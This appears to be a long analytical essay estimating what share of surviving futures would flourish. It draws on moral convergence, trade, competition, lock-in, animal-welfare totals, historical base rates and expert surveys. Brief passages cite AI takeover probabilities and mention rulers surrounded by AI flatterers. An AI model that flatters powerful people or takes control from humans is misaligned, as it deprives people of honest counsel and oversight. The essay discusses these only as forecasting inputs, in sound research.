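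Many past reforms succeeded because the victims campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, and people who never come into existence can't object.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find better arguments, but people don't have to take their advice. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers instead.

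Great wealth could make people more generous, because most selfish wants are easier to satisfy than the wish to help others. But some selfish wants may have no limit, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival has. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence that people a billion times richer would also give away only a small share of their income.

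The essay's main argument against convergence covers two theories of morality. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. Clever people may discover these facts, but could find them so alien that they ignore them or prefer not to learn them. According to anti-realism, there are no such facts, so people would have to reach the same view by reflecting on different preferences. Even two people who decide that only total happiness matters would have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these open choices "free parameters", and see no reason for different people to settle them all the same way.

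How much this matters depends on whether a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all others. If they are, a small disagreement about which are best can mean losing most of the value. If many uses are at least half as good as the best one, two people could disagree about every free parameter and still regard each other's galaxies as mostly-great. Anyone who doubts that a few uses are far better should therefore think both that the target is larger and that people can hit it with less agreement.

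### When a minority can trade

Even if only a few people aim at the good, they may get most of what they want by trading. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would get a future close to the best possible by their own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely way to reach a great future if such futures are a narrow target.

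Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this into a toy model with three kinds of powerful people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill space with flourishing beings of many kinds, which the model assumes is the right goal. "Rivals" want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. "Easygoers" want only the nearby galaxies. In an auction, easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, and the other two groups divide the rest. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of the possible value.

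Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and two in 10,000 are rivals. If chance decides who gets power, the results depend on how many people share it:

| People with power | Expected share of possible value | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 33% | almost 0% |

A group of 100 probably contains no bodhisattvas. A group of a million almost certainly contains about twice as many rivals as bodhisattvas, so the future is worth about a third of the best feasible one, which is below the one-half threshold for a mostly-great future. Going from 10,000 people to a million therefore slightly raises the expected value, but almost eliminates the chance of a mostly-great future, which is an artefact of setting the threshold at one half.

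The result depends heavily on how common rivals are. The model's author thinks it plausible that they are roughly as common as bodhisattvas, which would give bodhisattvas about half of distant space. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful. Their rough guess is that altruists are only about ten times as common among people with unlimited appetites for resources as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the right kind, these altruists would control about 1% of the contested resources. To control half, they would need to make up more than one in 20 of the population.

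Trade can't do much about this because people who all want most of the resources have little to offer one another. If Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, no act of worship serves both. Either could more easily trade with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Two people who each own a galaxy and want as much as possible might find a use for both galaxies that is nearly ideal for each. Even then, neither can get more than twice what they would have had alone.

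Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that can work even here. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. For example, a million people might each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy full of copies of themselves at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations, wherever it is, at 1. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gives up something worth 1,000 and gets something worth a million. The deal benefits everyone as long as the number of people is larger than the factor by which each prefers their private good, which is 1,000 in this example.

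However, each person would do even better if the others switched and they didn't. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, and lowering the threshold to 90% tempts people to leave the contributing to others. Someone could even alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can collect taxes for such goods.

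People might also pool their resources to pursue a worse good. A nationalist who values national glory 100 times as much as happy civilisations would rather pursue glory with a billion compatriots than happy civilisations with all ten billion people on Earth. So this trade makes great futures more likely only if the goods that large groups share are close to the best ones. Threats are a further danger, since people who can bargain can also use threats to extort concessions.

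### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

Few people have ever worked to make the whole world rich, but people's efforts to enrich themselves have done a lot to make it richer. A great future might similarly be a by-product of self-interest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something connects what is good for each person with what is best overall.

Self-interest could lead people towards a good future if total wellbeing is what matters and people can tell how good an experience is by having it. Selfish people would then look for the best experiences and find them. But they would have little reason to create additional happy people, and they might create miserable digital servants. The best experiences might also require a mind so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person.

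*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a more modest case. It assumes that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering only when that saves effort. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, and people will give up a little to avoid it, so better technology should reduce it. This is a reasonable argument for expecting less cruelty, though it depends on efficient methods being painless. It gives no reason to expect a great future on views that value scale. Someone who thinks a good future is one without suffering could find it much more encouraging.

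Institutions can help self-interested people produce better outcomes. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets will continue to allocate goods well in the far future, and that democracies can still correct errors and pay for public goods. It recommends adapting these institutions rather than inventing radically new ones. Democratic taxation could also solve the free-rider problem with moral public goods. But animals and possible future people don't have the money or votes that markets and democracies respond to.

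### Competition that nobody chose

Even people who agree about what is good may be unable to act on it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farming populations therefore grew larger and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Hunter-gatherers probably wouldn't have chosen this change, but they had no way to coordinate against it.

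In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario in which competition leads uploaded minds to outsource their thinking. They might begin by using a specialised module for arithmetic, then others for language and personal decisions. More efficient rivals would gradually replace uploads that insisted on doing their own thinking. The eventual result could be a complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because play, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

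Today's leisure is not much evidence against this. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, but uploads could copy themselves in moments and push average income back down to subsistence. Music and jokes may have evolved partly to show off hidden qualities, which an auditor might in future check directly. Bostrom claims only that past progress gives us little reason to rule out either scenario, not that either will happen.

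This could be a disaster even if people who still enjoy life survived. If they kept what they had while other agents took the rest of space, they would control an ever smaller share of the future's resources.

A country could tax the joyless way of working and subsidise the pleasant one, but it would then fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. Assadi considers whether separate powers might instead coordinate well enough to restrain competition, or whether defence might become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its rivals.

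If competition is certain to decide the future when all three protections are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

If each factor is 50%, the probability is 12.5%. It could be higher because a world government might fail to control competition or might collapse. But an evolutionary future needn't be bad. The definition requires only that almost nobody would have chosen it, and Assadi leaves open how good it would be.

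### Concentrated power and early lock-in

A singleton could stop harmful competition, but if only a few people control it, they may all have the wrong values. In the toy model above, 100 randomly chosen rulers have only about a 1% chance of including a bodhisattva. Real rulers would probably be even less likely to include one, because people who seize power together tend to have similar backgrounds. They might also surround themselves with human and AI flatterers and never hear a serious objection to their values.

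Forethought estimates that the ideal number of people with power for reaching a near-best future is between 10,000 and a million. The estimate isn't higher partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone willing and able to destroy everything. The range rests on guesses, including that bodhisattvas make up somewhere between one in a million and one in four people. The range is therefore better evidence that a tiny ruling group is dangerous than that any particular number is best. Majorities can also be a problem, since they might ban whatever a minority values most.

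Early lock-in would make such mistakes permanent. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems could preserve a set of values in great detail, since they needn't age or die and people could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. He presents this as a way for humanity to choose its future, but the same systems would preserve values just as well if people chose them carelessly next century, before anyone had reflected for long.

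Waiting to bargain could also make trade harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who bargained now might be satisfied with goods they can enjoy near home, leaving distant space to others. Once they had everything they wanted nearby, they might start wanting galaxies too. An early agreement could avoid this problem, provided it doesn't also fix everyone's values.

### The optimists' case

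Paul Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from evolution in a 2013 post, *Why might the future be good?*. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whether they eventually want to make others happy or to fill space with copies of themselves. He argued that natural selection therefore favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about later generations may have more children.

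Christiano thought this had been hard to see so far because animals rarely plan far ahead and children inherit only a rough copy of their parents' values. Machines that plan well and copy themselves exactly would remove both obstacles. He expected the remaining preferences to resemble people's stated moral views once short-sighted ones had lost their influence. He guessed that, with successful bargaining, the result would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values could achieve, but probably not a thousand times worse.

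His guess implies a future worth about 0.1, where 1 is the value of a future shaped entirely by his values. That is mediocre, though far better than nothing. His argument also works best if competition eventually ends, because otherwise patient people may have to keep postponing what they wanted the resources for.

*Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, objects that fanatics can be patient too. In one simulation, altruists who care about the long run start as 1% of the population and fanatics as 0.2%, but the fanatics spread their values somewhat faster. The altruists grow to about a fifth of the population and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing. The reply admits that fanatics probably won't keep such an advantage forever, but it is right that patience alone doesn't determine whose values win and that small differences in growth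 add up over long periods.

Others are optimistic even about dictators. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 blog post, is about "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if they knew more and were much wiser. The post argues that dictators do many terrible things to stay in power, and wouldn't need to once their position was secure. It adds that they have friends and family, and probably share most people's sense of beauty. A dictator who hated Bob might torture him, but would be unlikely to create trillions of new Bobs to torture. The post doesn't assume moral realism, and allows that people's values might diverge greatly as they reflect.

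Commenters were less sure, though they offered impressions rather than research. One argued that some people enjoy terrorising others, and that a selfish ruler might keep a small court and leave the rest of space unused. That commenter thought Putin controlling a superintelligent AI would be worse than human extinction. Another reader, commenting below a reply called *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, reported looking at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled fairly well, and the reader put the risk of a "god-emperor" with more sadism than empathy at about 10%.

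The blog post claims that Putin's ideal world would be pretty good compared with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. Even if this is true, his world could be worth much less than half of the best feasible one. The readers who expected a dictator to discover the good and pursue it were making a much stronger claim, which can be true only if there is broad convergence.

### Putting the routes into a tree

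The tree below starts from survival. Its inputs are illustrative and don't come from any of these authors. There is a 50% chance that no blocker, such as harmful competition or early lock-in, prevents people from steering. If there is no blocker, broad convergence has a 10% chance. If that fails, there is a 40% chance that enough people still aim at the good and can trade with the rest. Concentrated power lowers this last chance because it leaves fewer people to trade with.

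| Branch | Chance of this branch | Chance of a mostly-great future on it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocker | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Broad convergence | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Partial convergence and workable trade | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 27% | 1% | 0.3% |

The total is 8.4%, so about 92% of surviving futures lack flourishing. The figure for trade is only 20% because rivals may control most of the contested resources even when bargaining goes smoothly. The 1% in the last row is the upper end of a narrow target.

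Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Input | Range tried | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 20% to 90% | 3.3% to 15% |
| Broad convergence | 1% to 50% | 4.7% to 25% |
| Workable trade | 10% to 80% | 5.8% to 12% |
| Mostly-great future if trade works | 1% to 80% | 5.0% to 19% |
| Mostly-great future if neither happens | 0.1% to 10% | 8.1% to 11% |

The total is most sensitive to the chance of broad convergence. Each extra percentage point of convergence adds about 0.4 percentage points to the total, because a mostly-great future is nearly certain if convergence happens. Someone who accepts the free-parameters argument might set the chance of convergence at 1%. How much trade achieves then matters most, and raising that input from 1% to 80% raises the total from 0.9% to 17%. Doubling the chance of avoiding blockers doubles the total whatever the other inputs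 are, because blockers affect every route.

The inputs also affect one another. Suppose a world government ends harmful competition, which raises the chance of no blocker from 50% to 80%, but also concentrates power, which cuts the chance of workable trade from 40% to 10%. The total rises slightly, from 8.4% to 9.3%. If the same government made trade impossible, the total would fall to 7.9%.

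## Using past and present societies as evidence

The inputs to that tree are guesses about future societies. Past and present societies offer a rough check on those guesses. The base-rate method treats these societies as a sample of civilisations that survived and uses the fraction that flourished as a first estimate for future civilisations.

No past society could have come close to the best feasible future, so it is fairer to ask whether each achieved more than half of what its own resources and knowledge allowed. By this standard, slavery counts against an ancient city because the city could have given it up, but a lack of antibiotics does not.

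### The record of failure

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid a moral catastrophe. Their societies had some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, savage punishments, rigid castes and rule by a few. People, often including the victims, believed in these arrangements, which scarcity didn't force on anyone.

Animal farming is the clearest modern case. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Very roughly, 30 billion chickens, 100 billion farmed fish and 150 billion farmed shrimp are alive at any one time. A caged hen typically has less floor space than a sheet of paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, in which case the world may be no better now than it was centuries ago.

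People who care little about animals can reach a similar verdict. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and most religions hold that the majority of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. So the verdict doesn't depend much on which view is right. But MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that, on each view, the world has lost a significant fraction of its potential. If that fraction is less than half, the present world would still pass the test.

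### Catastrophes that nobody has noticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible.

One of Williams's two arguments is inductive. Nearly every other society had horrific blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were good. The Romans prided themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that his own generation is the first to get everything right. The first generation to do so would most likely have parents who got nearly everything right, and his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

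The other argument does not rely on historical evidence. A society can be wrong about who matters, what harms them, how to punish, how much to give to strangers and much else, and on many of these issues it can err in either direction. Suppose someone is 95% sure, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice is not catastrophic. The chance that none of the 15 practices is catastrophic is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

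Williams calls these figures conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude one another. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both far too harshly and far too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 54% to 75%. But if all 15 stemmed from the same mistake and always occurred together, the chance would be only 5%. Williams writes for moral realists, and an anti-realist would have to restate his worry in terms of what people would condemn after more reflection.

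His conclusion that hidden flaws are likely is plausible, but it is weaker evidence about flourishing than it looks because it doesn't show how much value those flaws destroy. His threshold for a catastrophe is a wrong comparable to seriously victimising about a million people a year, or one in 8,000 people now alive. A world could contain such a wrong and still achieve most of its potential, at least on views that add up wellbeing.

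### The record of improvement

In 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, and now fewer than one in 25 do. Over a similar period, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from roughly three quarters to about a tenth. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post, adds that slavery, genocidal war, torture as a punishment and the denial of political equality are all far less common than they were. It cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes this as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. The post also warns that if people are still improving, they probably have further to go.

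Optimists and pessimists can use the same history to reach different estimates of the share of surviving futures that flourish. Pessimists count how many societies have flourished so far and get a share near zero, while optimists extend the trend toward flourishing and get a much higher one.

However, whether the trend looks like progress or decline depends on the moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a total utilitarian might regret the shift to small families. If American women had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people would now be enjoying life in the United States. The growth of prisons and meat eating also looks like decline on that view.

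Values also don't change in the same direction in every country. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used surveys of about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to measure how widely countries' average answers to each of 40 questions were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In Australia the share who valued obedience fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

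On the seven questions that diverged most, average views in Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable while the other continents became more permissive, and the divergence levelled off in the later surveys. The study therefore counts against assuming that all societies are liberalising as rich Western countries have, but it isn't evidence of a worldwide moral decline.

### Adding up the present world

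A rough calculation shows how much our judgment of the present depends on animals. Each life gets a score from −1 (the worst possible for its species) to 1 (the best possible), with 0 as neutral. The calculation uses assumed averages of 0.5 for humans and −0.5 for farmed animals. Each species also needs a weight for how much its full range of welfare counts compared with a human's.

The first set of weights below is close to the one Kyle Fish used for a similar calculation on the EA Forum: 0.33 for a chicken, 0.06 for a fish and 0.03 for a shrimp. The weights in the second set are a tenth as large. The third set is based on neuron counts, as MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future*. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports MacAskill's result that humans outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one.

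The only wild animals in the table are fish. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, in *Longtermism and animals*, cite estimates of up to 10¹⁵ aquatic vertebrates alive today. Nobody knows whether their lives are good or bad on average, so the table includes values just below and just above neutral. The last column is based on an assumed ten million neurons per wild fish, compared with 80 billion for a human. One unit is a billion humans living the best possible lives.

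| Who counts | Full weights | A tenth of those | Neuron counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Humans and farmed animals | −6.2 | +3.0 | +3.9 |
| The same plus wild fish at −0.01 | −606 | −57 | +2.6 |
| The same plus wild fish at +0.01 | +594 | +63 | +5.1 |

The total for humans and farmed animals is negative at full weights, but becomes positive if the weights fall below about 39% of their full values (0.13 for a chicken). It also becomes positive at full weights if the average farmed animal is at −0.2 rather than −0.5. Leaving out shrimp doesn't change the sign at full weights. Fish found the same in his own version, though he warned that his totals are sensitive to the weights for chickens, fish and shrimp. The table omits about five billion pigs, cattle, sheep and goats, and including them would probably lower the totals a little.

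The full weights imply that three chickens with the best lives possible for chickens matter about as much as one human with the best life possible for a human. Many people would reject this, but their intuitions aren't neutral either, because most of them eat chickens.

Once wild fish count, total welfare depends almost entirely on them. At full weights, an average fish life less than a ten-thousandth of the way from neutral to the worst possible would be bad enough to cancel all human welfare. But most of these fish would be alive whether or not humans existed. If a civilisation's value is the difference it makes, only its effects on the number of fish and on their lives count. Those effects could still be enormous. If humans have reduced the number of wild fish by 1%, the missing fish have 75 times the weight of the whole human population at full weights. Whether that reduction is a great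 harm or a great benefit depends on whether the missing fish would have had good lives.

Adding and subtracting also assumes that happiness can make up for suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) sets out an argument, from plausible-looking principles, that when we compare populations, some suffering is too deep for any amount of wellbeing to make up for. If so, and if some beings alive today suffer that badly, even the positive total for humans alone could be wrong.

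The second row is directly relevant to flourishing. Suppose the present world could have human lives as they are now without farmed animals, for a total of 4.0. The present world achieves about three quarters of that potential if animals get a tenth of their full weights, and about 97% if they are weighted by neuron count. Animal farming alone therefore makes the present world a failure only if animals have fairly high weights. Someone who uses low weights needs other evidence, such as poverty or war, to reach the same verdict.

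### Anthis's review

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy Reese Anthis, 2022) lists many reasons to think that human survival and expansion into space would be good or bad, starting with historical progress on the positive side and historical harms on the negative side. Anthis's main objection to relying on progress is that it has mostly helped a narrow range of beings, so it may not extend to others. He adds that people often had selfish reasons to behave better, since extending rights can enlarge the workforce, and that Americans reported little change in happiness between 1972 and the pandemic even though they grew much richer.

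Anthis gave each argument a positive or negative score for how strongly it bears on the question. The scores add up to −7, or −410 if each extra point doubles an argument's strength. When he combined his own and other people's estimates in various ways, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

He rightly asks readers to take these numbers with "golf balls of salt". Under the doubling rule, one argument with a score of 10 counts for 1,024, while ten arguments with a score of 1 count for 20 in total, so the −410 mostly reflects a few high scores. An expected value near zero also doesn't determine the share of good futures. Half of them could be wonderful and half equally terrible, or nearly all of them could be worth very little. His review is most useful as a checklist that makes it harder to cite only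 the encouraging parts of history.

If people are mostly lazy rather than evil, technology may remove the reasons for present cruelty. Cars and tractors ended most of the work people forced on horses and mules, and meat grown from cells could similarly end most animal farming. Anthis accepts that technology may well end factory farming.

But technology also made factory farming possible. Farmers had to let chickens outdoors some of the time until they could buy synthetic vitamin D. And tractors replaced horses because they were stronger, not because horses suffered, so the next improvement in efficiency may not spare anyone. The possibility of better technology is a good reason not to project today's number of chickens into the far future. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the evidence from factory farming that people accept great suffering when it saves them money and the victims can't object.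 New kinds of minds could be in the same position as the chickens.

### How much weight the past deserves

A long list of societies that failed to flourish contains few independent cases, because societies conquer, trade with and copy one another. The Americas and Eurasia are closer to being separate trials, since both developed cities, slavery and human sacrifice with little or no contact. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success after k successes in n independent trials is (k + 1)/(n + 2), assuming every underlying rate was equally likely to begin with. If none of 200 societies flourished and we treat them all as independent, the estimate for the next one is about 0.5%. With ten independent failures it is about 8%, and with two it is 25%.

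People judging past and present societies today would probably have approved of whichever values had become dominant. This bias makes apparent progress weaker evidence of real progress, and it may also make past societies look worse than they were.

The historical record covers only societies that left evidence behind. The base rate of flourishing drawn from it would be too low if gentle societies are missing because they tended to lose wars to brutal ones, and too high if brutal societies tended to collapse early. No one could look back on a history in which humanity had already died out, which is a serious problem when using the past to estimate extinction risk. This problem matters less here, because the share being estimated already assumes survival.

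A bigger problem is that future societies may have abilities no past society had, such as designing minds, rearranging matter at will and settling other stars. These abilities could let people treat others well with almost no sacrifice, or let the effects of one bad decision spread across a galaxy. Anthis remarks that the more reliably we can reason about the long-term future, the less the historical record matters compared with the causes behind it. That seems right, and it is fairly clear that slavery and factory farming came about because powerful people gained from them and the victims had little or no say.

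It seems reasonable to give the base rate about a fifth of the weight and models of how the future might unfold the rest. With these weights, combining the tree's 8.4% with Laplace's estimates for ten cases and for two gives about 8% and 12% respectively. An optimist who starts at 60% would end up between 50% and 53%. The past deserves more weight if lock-in comes soon, because the people making the permanent choices would then be much like those who made the earlier ones.

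## Collecting and reading direct probability estimates

Another way to estimate the share of surviving futures that flourish is to ask people for their estimates. No published survey seems to have included this exact question, so the available numbers are answers to related questions.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covers 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. Of these researchers, 2,704 did so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares their answers with those of 524 researchers in a separate 2019 survey.

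| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 75% in both years because the middle answer for each outcome comes from a different person, so only the means form a probability distribution. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median because a minority of researchers gave it a very high probability.

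In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Estimates have changed over the years, but not in one direction. The median for "extremely good" was 20% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In a survey a decade earlier, reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from superintelligence at about one in three. The mean for those two outcomes combined was 27% in 2023, but the questions and respondents were different.

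These figures record what researchers thought in October 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* from late 2025 still lists the results as "coming soon". Newer surveys ask about other things, such as policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that over half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier development.

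The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a probability distribution for how large AI's impact will be by 2040, but not for whether it will be good or bad. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will compare with the rise of humans. A paradise and a permanent tyranny could both belong in the last group. The results also give a reason to avoid relying on old answers. Among superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) who answered twice, the most common top choice rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" in nine months.

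### Three people's numbers

Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, published a more useful set of categories in 2022, together with Rob Bensinger. They run from best to worst:

- Strong utopia: at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- Weak utopia: less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations.
- Pretty good: at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
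- Conscious meh: worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience.
- Unconscious meh: the same, with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

Soares gave odds for several scenarios. For the one in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens or alien AIs overpower them, his odds, in the order above, were 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0. Dividing by the total of 73 gives 14% for a strong utopia, 68% for a weak one, 3% for pretty good, 7% for each kind of meh and 1% for a weak dystopia. He put strong dystopia below 0.5% in every scenario. He called all these odds off the cuff and unstable.

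He also thought this scenario unrealistic. Without superintelligence, he gave humanity only a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe, with a 50% chance of losing it to evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing it to an AI that aliens had built and failed to control. That cuts the chance of a strong utopia under human control to about 3%. But if losing to aliens counts as extinction, because aliens aren't successors to life on Earth, strong utopias still make up 14% of surviving futures.

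The scenarios with superintelligence matter more for Soares's actual expectations. If humans solve every problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, he is practically certain of utopia. If they build one with anything like current methods, he expects a universe of almost no value. His mostly-great share is therefore roughly the probability he gives to humanity solving alignment in this very strong sense. One reader objected that the good scenario is good by definition. This is nearly true, because the scenario assumes that humans have already solved everything MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about after alignment, such as whose values the AI serves and whether people ever agree. Soares could therefore give the same final number as MacAskill and Moorhouse while disagreeing with them about nearly every step used to reach it.

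Paul Christiano's estimates separate some of these steps. In 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, but a 46% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up" its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Of the 24-point difference, 9 points were for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war. The remaining 15 were for other failures, including a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments. These are the clearest cases of survival without flourishing, because people are alive and AI has not taken over, but the future is still spoiled.

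These numbers are three years old too. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He sounds more worried there, but the quote doesn't include a percentage.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, given survival, was below 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about steering, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them in more depth. He raised it because of the prospects of moral agreement and trade, but kept it low because he had doubts about both.

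The expected value of surviving futures limits the share that are mostly great, meaning worth more than 0.5, but doesn't usually determine it. Suppose no surviving future is worse than extinction, which is worth 0. If a fraction g of surviving futures are mostly great, they contribute more than 0.5g to the average, so g must be less than twice the average. An expected value of 10% therefore allows a mostly-great share of anything from zero, if every future is worth 0.1, to just under 20%. If every future is worth either 0 or 1, the share equals the expected value, but otherwise the two would match only by coincidence.

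Terrible futures remove the upper limit on the share of futures that are mostly-great. If 60% of surviving futures are worth 0.6 and the other 40% are worth −0.7, the expected value is 8%, well within MacAskill's range, even though most of these surviving futures are mostly-great.

### The numbers on one scale

The next table converts each estimate into the share of surviving futures that are mostly great. The ranges reflect details the original questions left unspecified, not the estimators' uncertainty.

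| Estimate | Futures it covers | Mostly-great share | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' means, 2023 | Those with human-level AI | 0% to 25% | Only "extremely good" futures qualify, and "extremely bad" means extinction |
| Soares, 2022 | No superintelligence, no conquest by aliens | 14% to 88% | Strong utopias qualify, weak ones may, and the rest don't |
| Christiano, 2023 | The period after powerful AI | 0% to 59% | No irreversibly messed-up future qualifies |
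| MacAskill, 2025 | Forethought's Surviving | 0% to 20% | No future is worse than extinction |

Soares's range is so wide because he defines the lower bound of "weak utopia" in words rather than as a number. A universe of glorious human civilisations could be worth 0.9 or 0.001, depending on how much better the best alien-looking future would be. His scale also has no separate category for extinction. Extinction leaves an empty universe, so it falls under "unconscious meh", and the 88% assumes that all of that category is extinction.

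Christiano's upper limit is the 54% of cases in which humanity hasn't ruined its future, divided by the 91% in which civilisation survives, assuming the 9 points for other mass deaths all mean extinction. (A takeover counts as survival because it leaves an AI civilisation behind.) But a future that is still open ten years after powerful AI may not become a great one. In 2013 Christiano guessed that even successful bargaining would produce about a tenth of what his own values could achieve. If he still thinks so, most of the futures in that 54% are mediocre.

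The researchers' answers are the hardest to convert. The survey's example of an "extremely good" outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing. Common-sense utopia surely meets that description, although on a linear view it achieves almost none of the best feasible value. The question was also about the impact of AI, not about how good the future will be. Someone who expected a wonderful future with or without human-level AI could honestly have answered "more or less neutral", so even the 25% limit may not hold. And because the question was about the impact on humanity, a researcher could have rated a future as extremely good even if billions of digital minds suffered in it.

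The illustrative tree's estimate of 8.4% lies within every range except Soares's, which applies to a world he doesn't expect. This only weakly supports the estimate, because almost any number below 20% would also fit those ranges.

Estimates of dystopia are even rarer. Soares's 1% is the only figure here for futures worse than nothing, and it applies to one hypothetical scenario. Christiano's 15 percentage points combine dystopia with milder failures, and "extremely bad" in the researchers' survey could mean extinction, disempowerment or something worse than either.

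### Why people's answers are unreliable

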